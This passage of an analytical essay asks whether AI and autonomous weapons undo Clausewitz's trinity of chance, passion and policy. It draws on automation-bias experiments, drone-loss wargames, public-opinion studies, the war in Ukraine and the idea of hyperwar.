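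- A cause can come from outside whatever people chose to study. A general who has modelled the enemy's army in detail may lose because of a revolt in his own capital, and more computing power does not help if nobody thought to include the capital.

### Friction that AI removes and friction that it adds

Hoffman did not say whether AI would leave armies with more friction or less overall, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the total. The sources of friction are easier to identify. AI and automation clearly reduce some of them:

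- **Fatigue.** A program checks a radar picture as carefully in its twentieth hour as in its first.
- **Fear.** Software does not panic when someone shoots at it.
- **Slow reports.** Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that an American corps using the Maven system needed only twenty people to find targets about as well as a cell of more than two thousand had done during the Iraq war.

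AI also adds sources of friction that armies did not have before, or makes old ones worse:

- **Deception of sensors.** Breaking Defense (2019) described an experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda by less than 1 per cent, too little for a person to notice, and the software identified it as an ape. Armies have always fooled each other with dummy guns and false radio messages. But a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy.
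- **Failure outside the training data.** *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal story from the Vietnam War. Officers fed a computer all their data, asked when they would win, and went home for the weekend. On their return they found a card that read "You won in 1965."
- **Unforeseen interaction between two systems.** In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than a million dollars. One seller's program kept its price just below a rival's, while the rival's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round until it passed $23 million.

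An army cannot see its enemy's code, so it cannot test how the two sides' programs will interact until they fight.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) describes a more mundane kind of friction. Staff in modern headquarters spend much of their time connecting systems, negotiating access to data and correcting faulty settings. Systems that commanders bought to reduce uncertainty have become a new source of it.

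#### Two swarms at a river crossing

Suppose two armies each send 100 armed drones to fight over a river crossing, with no human steering them. Each swarm's program combines what all its drones detect and assigns targets several times a second. Fatigue and fear don't affect the fighting, and no report arrives late.

A model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives a first estimate of the result. It assumes that each side loses drones at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If *B* and *R* are the numbers of blue and red drones, and *k* is the rate at which one drone destroys others, then

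d*B*/d*t* = −*kR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*kB*.

*B*² − *R*² therefore stays the same throughout the fight. If both sides start with 100 drones, the difference is zero, and the swarms wear each other down until almost nothing is left of either. Now suppose sunlight reflected off the water briefly confuses one side's cameras, and no planner could have known which side it would be. If it is blue, and blue loses five drones before it shoots back, the difference between the squares is 100² − 95² = 975. Red then destroys the whole blue swarm and has about 31 drones left, since 31² is roughly 975.

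Lanchester's model assumes that the drones keep doing the same thing, but these programs also respond to each other. Blue's designers programmed its swarm to scatter after a sudden loss, in case it has flown into an ambush. Red's program has learned from simulations that enemies who scatter are usually fleeing, so most of the red swarm gives chase. The blue drones regroup over a village two kilometres downstream. Less than a minute after the first shot, the swarms are fighting over people's houses and hardly a drone is left at the crossing. Neither commander ordered this, and both programs worked as their designers intended.

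Both armies could have simulated the battle a million times beforehand and learned a good deal about reflections and about their odds. But each would have practised against its own guess at the enemy's program. If blue's designers found out that red chases scattered drones, they could make blue scatter on purpose to lure red away from the crossing. Red's designers would then have a reason to change their rule, perhaps the night before the battle.

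No officer could have usefully intervened in that minute. The human judgment in this battle came earlier, when people decided how much the crossing was worth and whether the drones could fight over the village.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that relying on AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, such as recognising a tank in a photograph or forecasting an attack. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, AI may predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

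The same distinction applies to a ship's captain whose software reports a 90 per cent chance that an approaching aircraft is an attacker and a 10 per cent chance that it is an airliner. If he weighs each harm by its probability, he should fire unless he thinks that shooting down an airliner is more than nine times as bad as letting an attacker through. Two captains who accept the same prediction could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions.

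Their economic argument is that when something becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it. Cheaper bread increases the demand for butter, and cheaper prediction increases the demand for judgment. They expect machines to do well or badly depending on the data and on how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do better, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and may lead to attacks on the wrong targets |
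| Difficult judgments | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Most problems in combat involve poor data and difficult judgments, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to need better-educated people, including junior soldiers who can tell when a prediction rests on bad data. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) similarly expects officers to spend less time assembling a picture of the battle and more time interpreting it and judging risks. He also doubts that past reliability is enough reason to trust a machine's output.

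The argument is persuasive about staff officers, but it is weaker than it seems as a defense of Clausewitz's second tendency. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, much of *coup d'œil* is prediction, since the commander grasps a confused situation from very little information. If machines become better at this, people would still decide what outcomes are worth, but much of that work belongs to policy. The commander's courage to act before there is proof is harder to classify, because it depends partly on how likely he thinks success is and partly on how much he is willing to lose.

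Goldfarb and Lindsay also admit that if people can state their judgments precisely in advance, one person's judgment can govern many machine decisions. This would concentrate judgment at the top of an army. In the swarm battle, a few people could decide how much a village matters, and thousands of drones would follow that decision in places those people had never seen.

The claim that machines have no understanding of why a prediction matters looks weaker now than it did in 2020. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, language models weighed a state's aims and reputation as well as the odds. But even if a model can identify what a government should care about, it has no authority to decide that. This kind of judgment stays with people unless they hand it over, whatever machines can do.

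### Whether a program could command

An article in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape command decisions, and considers commanders who would carry out brilliant strategies they might not understand. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen reject such a role for AI in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that command requires abductive reasoning and, according to The Daily Beast's *The Military’s Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun*, that war is logically "undecidable". If so, there is no correct move for any amount of data or computing power to find.

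In mathematics, a problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. People cannot compute the answer to such a problem either. A commander only has to choose better than the opponent, and a program might do that without finding a perfect move. Undecidability is therefore a good argument that machines cannot remove chance, but it gives little support to the claim that people must always command.

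Hunter and Bowen also point out that chess and Go have no fog of war, since both players can see the whole board. But in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where players cannot see each other's cards, and Clausewitz thought that war resembled a game of cards more than any other human activity. The better objection is that the rules of poker stay the same, while in war, as Beyerchen says, the enemy is often trying to change whatever rules there are.

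Their prediction that narrow AI would remain a "halfwit tactician" was about systems built for a single task. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) extend the argument to language models. They describe a July 2025 exercise at the US Army War College in which Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The AI system in the exercise, which ran GPT-4o, never mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent.

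The exercise is weak evidence for this. The students did not mention Taiwan either. The lead facilitator noticed, and remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it dropped out of the news. He had recognised a pattern from past classes, the kind of reasoning Wilcox and Metcalf say machines are limited to. They call their evidence anecdotal, and the model was already old when they published. The exercise is a better illustration of Poincaré's last kind of chance, because neither the students nor the program looked outside the scenario in front of them.

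### Whether officers would stop judging

People may lose the ability to decide even if they keep the authority. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that *coup d'œil* depends on practice and that officers who rely on AI will practise less. They describe three ways this happens. Officers defer to a machine even when it is wrong (automation bias). Officers who all use similar models come to share the same blind spots, which an enemy can exploit ("algorithmic monoculture"). Designers build political choices into a system where its users cannot see them ("delegated infopolitik"). Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that officers write out the reasoning behind their decisions, that colleagues routinely challenge it, and that headquarters keep the means to work without computers.

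As evidence of automation bias, they claim that people in high-stakes operations accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. The experiments on military targets found that people deferred much less.

#### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they received advice after answering and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The experimenters attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst and described it as either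 thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the advice came from AI. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overrate their understanding of it. But the rates measure all reliance on the advice, some of which was sensible because the advice was often right.

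In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated respondents of similar age from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets followed the AI's advice about 8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are shares of all the rounds it counted, including those in which the AI was right.

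Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, but nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, which is roughly how an army would want its officers to respond to advice.

According to Kahn and colleagues, both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the respondent's first answer, although they say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted it. If 702 people did five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 1,592. Some of the people who "rejected" good advice therefore probably had the right answer already.

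Both experiments may also understate how much officers would defer in practice, because respondents had to commit themselves before they heard the advice, while an officer using targeting software often sees the suggestion first. In another War College game, in July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team ask its AI system for a plan at an early stage. The plan ignored limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. This is only one team, but it supports Wilcox and Metcalf's advice that people should think about a problem before they consult the machine.

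None of this tests Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's more serious claim, that officers lose *coup d'œil* over a career. The cadets finished the survey in a median of twelve minutes, whereas finding out whether skill fades would require following officers for years and testing them regularly without their software.

### Whether machines might judge better than frightened soldiers

Human judgment in battle is often bad, so preserving it is not obviously good. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment.

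Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that robots could behave better than soldiers in such situations because they do not need to protect themselves. A drone can wait for a clearer view of a doubtful target because the delay puts a machine at risk, not a soldier. An article in War Room (2025), the Army War College's online journal, also questions the common belief that intuition gives people an inherent advantage over AI.

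Relying too much on automation has also killed people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents to a series of human and machine failures. They write that the failures began with an error in an automated aid and that the crews' habit of relying on automatic settings made them worse.

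Both cases concern identifying an aircraft, which is prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Data for this task are fairly plentiful, and machines will probably eventually do it better than frightened sailors. That is a good reason for an army to let software identify aircraft, but a much weaker reason to let it decide whether to hold a city, because nobody has thousands of comparable cities to learn from and people disagree about what holding one is worth.

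Clausewitz's second tendency requires someone, or something, to exercise judgment amid uncertainty, though that judgment need not be good. A program that gambles on a weak point in the enemy's line does the same job as a daring general, but it is less clear that the program is daring, because it has no life or reputation to lose. A strategist who cares only about how the battle goes can ignore this difference. For anyone who takes Clausewitz's "free activity of the soul" literally, a war in which programs commanded both sides would have lost part of its second tendency, even if nobody could predict who would win.

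### Removed, moved or increased

Combat delegated to AI is still subject to chance, but much of that chance comes from designers' assumptions, the data, and untested interactions between programs rather than from tired, frightened or badly informed soldiers. In Zaporizhzhia, a drone that could recognise its target crashed into a wall before reaching it.

AI may also make rare disasters more likely while it reduces ordinary mistakes. Suppose that each of 100 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of shooting at the wrong target in a battle, independently of the others. On average one of them will do so, and ten will almost never do so at once. If 100 drones replace them, all running the same program, and that program picks the wrong target in 1 per cent of battles, the average is still one mistake per battle, but whenever one drone attacks the wrong target, they all do. Even if the program were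 five times as reliable as the soldiers, all 100 drones would attack the wrong target in one battle out of 500. An army can reduce this risk by using several different programs, though they may still fail in the same situations if their designers trained them on similar data.

Machines therefore fail the removal test for chance as uncertainty, and much better machines would fail it too, because both sides would have them. The result of the proportion test is less clear. So far, software has taken over only some of the work of finding and sorting targets. If armies let programs command whole operations, far fewer people would exercise the judgment Clausewitz described, and most of them would do so before the fighting began.

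## Whether war without soldiers would still be driven by passion

People who think AI breaks Clausewitz's trinity usually start with passion. Software can estimate odds and follow a policy, but it has no enemies. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Hatred and enmity are present in every war.
2. Soldiers supply much of this feeling, because in battle other people are trying to kill them and their friends.
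3. Autonomous weapons feel neither fear nor hatred.
4. If autonomous weapons do all the fighting, passion disappears and the trinity loses one of its three tendencies.

There is good evidence that battle produces hatred. *Where Has All the Hatred Gone?*, Mark Stout's article in War on the Rocks, quotes a 1943 paper by Frank Sargent, a private in an American infantry division. Sargent noticed that new soldiers arrived with no reason to hate anybody, which he thought made them careless and more afraid of the enemy. They learned to hate after seeing bodies piled up for burial. "Hate is like gin," he wrote. "It takes a while, and then, suddenly, it hits you." Eisenhower had the paper published for his forces in North Africa, and the chief of staff then sent it to the whole Army.

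In the second book of *On War*, Clausewitz writes that combat stirs up hostile feeling even between armies whose nations do not hate each other. He says a man who suffers violence wants revenge on his attacker sooner than on the superior who ordered the attack.

The usual reply is that removing soldiers would not remove passion from war, because Clausewitz linked passion mainly with the people, who would still be there. The family of a student killed by a drone at a petrol station can hate Russia without meeting a Russian soldier. Leaders can also be frightened or vengeful without going near a battlefield.

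The reply works well for a country under invasion, but less well for a strong state that sends drones far from home. Stout points out that Western countries have "largely removed the people from military affairs" by relying on small professional armies. Hoffman expects robots to detach the public further. If a population hardly notices a war and machines fight it, neither the public nor soldiers contribute much passion, at least on that side.

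### War by algebra

In the first chapter of *On War*, Clausewitz warns that theorists of "civilised" war might mistakenly regard it as a purely intelligent act by governments and imagine it gradually freeing itself from passion. On this view, governments would eventually not need the "physical masses of combatants". They could compare the strengths of the two armies and act on the result, in what Graham's translation calls "a kind of algebraic action". If one king had 60,000 men and the other 40,000, for example, the weaker king would hand over the disputed province and both armies would stay at home.

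Clausewitz rejected the idea of war without passion for two reasons. Theorists had been moving towards it, he wrote, until the most recent wars showed they were wrong, by which he apparently meant the campaigns of 1813–15 against Napoleon. He also argued that because war is an act of force, "it belongs necessarily also to the feelings". Even a war that does not begin in hatred will produce some, he thought, and how much depends on how important the interests at stake are and how long the fighting lasts.

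Clausewitz says that if feeling disappeared, governments would not need soldiers. It does not follow that if soldiers disappeared, feeling would too. So although the passage sounds like a prediction of robot war, it does not support the claim that robots would end passion.

However, his second reason has a gap. Force stirs up feeling because it hurts people, and he had no reason to consider force that destroys only machines.

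Alloui-Cros cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars break out because at least one side misjudges its relative power and will. If AI reduced these misjudgments, it might more often advise against fighting, and war by algebra might seem possible after all. But an enemy's power is much easier to count than its will, which Clausewitz thought one could only estimate from the strength of the motives behind it. Compagnoni notes that a passionate human commander could overrule a machine's estimate. A machine facing human opponents might have to use violence simply because they did not behave as it had calculated.

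### When only machines are destroyed

Suppose states A and B both claim a stretch of coast where 200,000 people live. Each sends 10,000 uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles. B's machines destroy all of A's, and B has 3,000 left. If nobody has died yet, why should A give up the coast?

Clausewitz would say that one side gives in when its situation is worse than the sacrifice the other demands and it does not expect that to improve soon. Losing 10,000 machines does not obviously meet this condition, because a side whose factories still work can build more.

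A's government could try to decide by calculation. Suppose a new fleet would cost 15 billion dollars and have a 40 per cent chance of winning the coast back. If the coast is worth 20 billion to A, the expected gain is 0.4 × 20 = 8 billion, less than the fleet costs, so A should stop. If the coast is worth 50 billion, the expected gain is 20 billion and A should build the fleet.

The value of the coast, though, depends on how much A's people care about it and whether they could bear to see B's flag there. Clausewitz wrote that the same political object can have completely different effects on different peoples, and that a trivial quarrel can cause an explosion between states that are hostile enough. Passion can therefore decide whether a war continues even if no soldiers fight in it.

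B also has to do something with its victory, and what it has to do depends on how A and the coast's inhabitants respond.

| What happens after the battle | What B does next | Whom B's force reaches |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the loss and the inhabitants obey | Occupies the coast | Nobody |
| A starts building another fleet | Bombs the factories | Workers and their neighbours |
| A sends infantry | Attacks them with its machines | Soldiers |
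| The inhabitants strike, sabotage machines or refuse to leave | Arrests or shoots them | Civilians |

The conflict ends without casualties only if A and the inhabitants give way at once. They might do so because the coast matters little to them, or because B has 3,000 armed machines and A has nothing left to stop them from reaching its cities. In the second case, A submits to the threat of force, even though B's machines have not harmed anyone.

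In an old Roman story told by Livy, Rome and Alba Longa agreed to settle a war by a fight between three brothers from each side. The last surviving Roman won, and Alba submitted with the Roman army present. Alba's leader soon betrayed Rome in another battle, and the Romans destroyed the city. The result of the brothers' fight was binding only as long as the losers feared the consequences of ignoring it.

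The claim in *Ghost in the Machine* that people must die for wars to end is therefore slightly too strong. Force has to be able to reach people, and the losing side has to believe that it will. Without that threat, a battle between machines would be something like a match whose result the loser could ignore. It would not meet the definition of war, because neither side would be forcing the other to do anything.

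### A Taste of Armageddon

The *Star Trek* episode "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967), which both Alloui-Cros and Compagnoni cite, imagines a different way to fight without armies. Two planets, Eminiar and Vendikar, have been at war for 500 years and have agreed to fight by computer simulation instead of with real weapons. The computers work out which citizens each attack would have killed, and those people report to disintegration chambers. Each planet keeps to the agreement because the other would answer a breach with real bombs.

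The war in the episode resembles Clausewitz's "war by algebra", since the governments act on calculated results and need no combatants. It has no soldiers to feel hatred, but people still die, and fear of the real weapons keeps the arrangement in place.

Captain Kirk destroys Eminiar's computers, so both planets face the prospect of a real war. He tells Eminiar's leaders that they have made war "neat and painless" and so have had no reason to stop it. The horror of a real war makes them negotiate, as he hoped.

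The episode's writers chose its ending, so it isn't evidence of how governments would behave, but it is a reminder that passion can end wars as well as feed them. People get tired of a war because it frightens them and kills people they love. A war in which machines destroyed other machines would give them less reason to want peace, though they might eventually object to the cost. This makes Hoffman's point about public detachment more troubling, because the two sides could keep fighting even if neither hated the other very much.

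### Paul Kahn and riskless war

In a machines-only war, neither side risks its soldiers' lives. So far, it has been much more common for only one side to avoid that risk. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days until Serbia gave in. NATO lost nobody in combat, while its bombs killed about 500 civilians, by Human Rights Watch's estimate.

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the American legal scholar Paul Kahn starts from the ordinary view that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong as individuals. A conscript may never have wanted the war, but enemy soldiers may shoot him because he is a danger to them, and he may shoot back for the same reason. If one army faces no risk, its enemies are no danger to it, and this justification fails. Kahn concludes that without reciprocal risk, warfare must become policing, which has different rules of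 engagement and different institutions. Police officers, for example, may not shoot people merely for belonging to the other side.

In a 2015 chapter, Simpson applies the argument to soldiers with enhanced bodies or abilities. He writes that when a "Superpower" faces an "Underdog" that cannot threaten it, the standard justification for the Superpower's killing breaks down.

Kahn's argument depends on treating self-defence as the soldier's main justification for killing, but a soldier may also kill to defend others. Serbian troops in Kosovo threatened Albanian civilians even when they posed no threat to a pilot at 15,000 feet. In Ukraine, a drone pilot in a cellar may be fairly safe while the infantry he protects are not. The argument is strongest where a state uses machines against people who threaten nobody, or who threaten only its machines.

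Even if Kahn is right that riskless killing needs a different justification, unjustified killing can still be war. NATO used force to make Serbia's government do its will, and Serbian gunners shot back. Kahn's argument matters for passion mainly because it suggests that the two sides would feel differently. The side without risk may come to see its enemies as suspects or as a nuisance. The side under attack cannot hurt the forces attacking it, so it has a reason to look for people it can reach, such as civilians or politicians.

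The safer side probably would not adopt the restraint of police. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* that because drones carry little military or political risk, governments are tempted to use them more often and to relax the rules for using them. He thinks the United States did relax its rules, by presidential decision and without public debate.

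### What officers did after losing a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022) uses these incidents in *Wargame of Drones* to introduce his theory of remote-controlled restraint. He expects governments to retaliate less after losing a machine than after losing a crewed aircraft, because they feel less anger and less need to damage the enemy's forces.

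The two incidents differed in other ways. Syrian rebels shot the jet's pilot as he parachuted down, which gave Russia a separate reason to bomb them. Lin-Greenberg therefore designed a wargame in which only the aircraft changed.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams of three to five. Each team played American planners helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

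All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three with a dead crew.

The discussions differed in tone as well. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" His team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." After the loss of a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of the teams that had lost a crew decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although this would violate international law and might lead to more deaths.

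Even then, all the teams talked mostly about deterring another attack and avoiding a wider war, and nobody used words like "vengeance". Teams that had lost a drone still wanted to respond, and proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. In Clausewitz's terms, losing only a machine removed most of the hostile feeling but left a good deal of hostile intention.

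Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment with 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Deaths alone therefore don't explain the difference, and the officers apparently thought that shooting at a person was a different sort of act from shooting at a machine.

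This is the most direct evidence that fighting between machines would involve less passion. However, all the players were American, they lost one drone, and they faced a scripted enemy that could not retaliate. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could lead to stronger responses, particularly from states with few drones.

#### More crises and less anger

Governments may also take more risks with drones because losing them provokes less anger. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asked experts and members of the public whether they would send an aircraft into a contested area, whether they would shoot down another country's aircraft there, and how they would respond to the loss of one of their own. Some read about a drone and others about a crewed aircraft. According to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, almost 70 per cent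 would send a drone, but only 38 per cent would send a crewed aircraft. Seventy-one per cent would shoot down an enemy drone, compared with 58 per cent for a crewed aircraft.

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts that drones make conflict more frequent but argues that these conflicts are less likely to escalate. Whether this means more wars depends on the sizes of the two effects, and nobody has reliable numbers for either. For example, if drones raised the number of crises from 10 to 20 and cut the share that became wars from 30 per cent to 10, there would be two wars instead of three. If they cut the share only to 20 per cent, there would be four.

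### Public support when no soldiers are at risk

If passion belongs mainly to the people, it matters whether they care less about a war when their own soldiers are safe. Early survey experiments suggested that people are more willing to support a war in that case. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) tested whether drones would make Americans too ready to approve military action, and found more support for drone strikes than for sending ground troops. A dissertation, *Prone to Drone*, found the same in a series of experiments and attributed the difference to people seeing drones as less risky.

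In 2020, Walsh and Jared McDonald tried to correct a flaw in these comparisons. Leaders often choose drones for places where troops would be in particular danger, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a different sort of conflict from people who read about ground troops. McDonald and Walsh therefore told respondents that the weather had determined whether the military used drones or ground troops. Support then did not differ between the two. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists this study as a failed replication of the 2018 book.

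In another of Walsh's experiments, which the legal blog Lawfare summarised, the baseline was a drone strike that would probably succeed, with no American casualties and no civilian deaths. Other versions each changed one thing, describing a raid with about 25 American casualties, a drone strike that was unlikely to succeed, or one that would kill civilians. Civilian deaths seemed to reduce support the most. If so, replacing soldiers with machines removes military casualties, which matter less to public opinion than people often suppose, but leaves the civilian deaths that matter more.

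The experiments give weak support to Hoffman's idea of a detached public because they measure reactions to a few sentences about a single operation, while his idea concerns a war that drags on for years. They also mostly ask Americans, often about attacks on terrorists. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 summary of a cross-national experiment, warns that this may inflate approval. Someone may also support a drone attack because he hardly thinks about the people it will hit, so approval doesn't necessarily show hatred of the enemy.

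### Ukrainians and Russians under machine attack

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how machines affect passion in a long war, although hundreds of thousands of soldiers have also been fighting in it. Distance clearly does not stop attackers from being cruel. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry reported that Russian drone pilots around Kherson had deliberately hunted civilians, killing almost 150 people in less than a year. The pilots could see whom they were chasing, and Russian Telegram channels posted videos of the attacks. Because the drones were remotely piloted, the pilots' feelings could still affect each attack. A program that chose its own targets would not enjoy the hunt, but the officer who sent it to attack a city might hate the people there as much as a pilot would.

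Ukrainians mostly responded to the invasion with determination. In a July 2022 survey experiment comparing strategies, expected deaths and the risk of nuclear escalation did not persuade them to give up territory or political autonomy. Gallup found that 73 per cent wanted to fight until victory in 2022, but only 24 per cent did in July 2025, when 69 per cent wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. Drones were attacking Ukrainian cities every night by then, but many soldiers had also died and American support had become less certain, so the polls cannot isolate the effect of machines. People who want negotiations can also still hate the enemy.

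Russia's response to an attack in June 2025 complicates Lin-Greenberg's result. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and used them to destroy or damage bombers on the ground, apparently without killing anyone at the airfields. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that he would have to respond. A few days later Russia attacked Ukraine with hundreds of drones and missiles, killed several people, and called the attack retaliation for "terrorist acts". Those acts probably also included attacks on railway bridges that had killed seven people, and Russia was already bombing Ukraine most nights. Still, losing bombers that carry nuclear weapons is a serious loss and a humiliation, and a government can be furious about losing machines that matter that much.

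#### Surrendering to a robot

People have also surrendered to machines on the battlefield. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at an American drone because they had learned that shells from a battleship followed it. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. A commander watching the video decided to spare him, and the drone dropped a note telling him to follow it to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken a Russian position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. After one robot blew up at the entrance to their dugout and another approached, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender.

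In each case, fear of death made people give in, and the machine did not have to hate or fear anything for this to work. But a person on the attacking side was watching and could decide not to kill. If the Russian at Bakhmut had gestured to a drone like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, which had a list of objects to recognise and no radio link, nobody would have seen him.

These surrenders came from a few soldiers, and a state is harder to frighten. The Russian army kept fighting after some of its men followed a drone into captivity. But the surrenders show that force can affect people's feelings when a machine applies it, as the last three rows of the coastal example require.

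### Where the hatred goes

Removing soldiers would not by itself remove passion from war. For passion to disappear, both peoples would have to be indifferent to what they were fighting over, and neither could feel threatened by the other's machines. Two governments might fight this way over a small dispute, as eighteenth-century cabinets did in Clausewitz's account, but they would be unlikely to do so if one side wanted to conquer the other.

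Passion could weaken a good deal on the side that sends the machines. The officers Lin-Greenberg studied cared much less about losing a Predator than about losing a crew, and a distant war fought by drones gives the sender's public few deaths to be angry about. The people those drones attack have as much reason to be afraid and vengeful as before. Delegation therefore makes passion more uneven between the two sides, and a strong state's public could hardly notice a war that the enemy's people will not forgive. The proportion test is probably met for the sender, but it is not met for the people under attack, whose hatred may well grow.

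Machines may also change whom people hate. Clausewitz's soldier wants revenge on the man who attacked him, but no such man is behind an autonomous drone's individual attack. Its victims can blame the officer who launched it, the company that made it or the government that bought it, and many will probably blame the whole nation. Nobody has yet studied whether they do. If they do, combat would involve less personal hatred, but hatred between peoples would grow, and that is where Clausewitz thought hatred mainly lay.

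## Whether governments would still direct the fighting

Hatred can keep a war going long after it has stopped serving either side's purpose. Clausewitz relied on policy to prevent this. In his view, a government has to decide whether to fight, set the war's aim, and match its force to that aim. A quarrel over fishing rights, for example, does not justify bombing a capital. The government also has to be able to stop the war. He wrote that once the effort exceeds the value of the political object, the government must give up the object and make peace.

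Clausewitz wrote that political considerations influence the plan for a war, a campaign and often even a battle, but do not decide where an army posts its guards or sends its patrols. A ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile therefore takes almost no control away from the government, while a program that chose which city to attack would take away a great deal.

Clausewitz also considered whether war, once policy had started it, might replace policy and follow its own laws, like a mine that can explode only in the way someone has set it. He thought not, because a real war is more than a single blow and lasts long enough for a government to change its course. AI threatens the third tendency, war's subordination to policy, mainly by making it doubtful that governments would have enough time to do so.

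### Hyperwar

*On Hyperwar* (Allen and Husain, 2017), an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, defines hyperwar as conflict in which people take almost no part in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so responses come nearly at once. John Allen was a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan. Amir Husain ran an AI company, which gave him a commercial interest in the idea. Competition would bring hyperwar about, because if one side's machines finish the cycle in a second while the other side's wait a minute for an officer to decide, the slower side keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed, and its government will be tempted to remove the officer too.

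In air defence, short warning times create pressure to delegate decisions to AI. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 250 metres a second reaches the ship in 100 seconds. An officer can decide about one such missile in that time, but could hardly decide about fifty.

Speed could also start fights that nobody chose. On 6 May 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another helped drive American share prices down steeply within minutes. The fall ended after an exchange automatically halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". Enemies have no shared body like the exchange that could stop both of them. If two border batteries each answered any attack ten seconds later with twice as many shells as they received,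 one accidental shell would lead to 1,024 shells in the tenth answer, 100 seconds after the accident.

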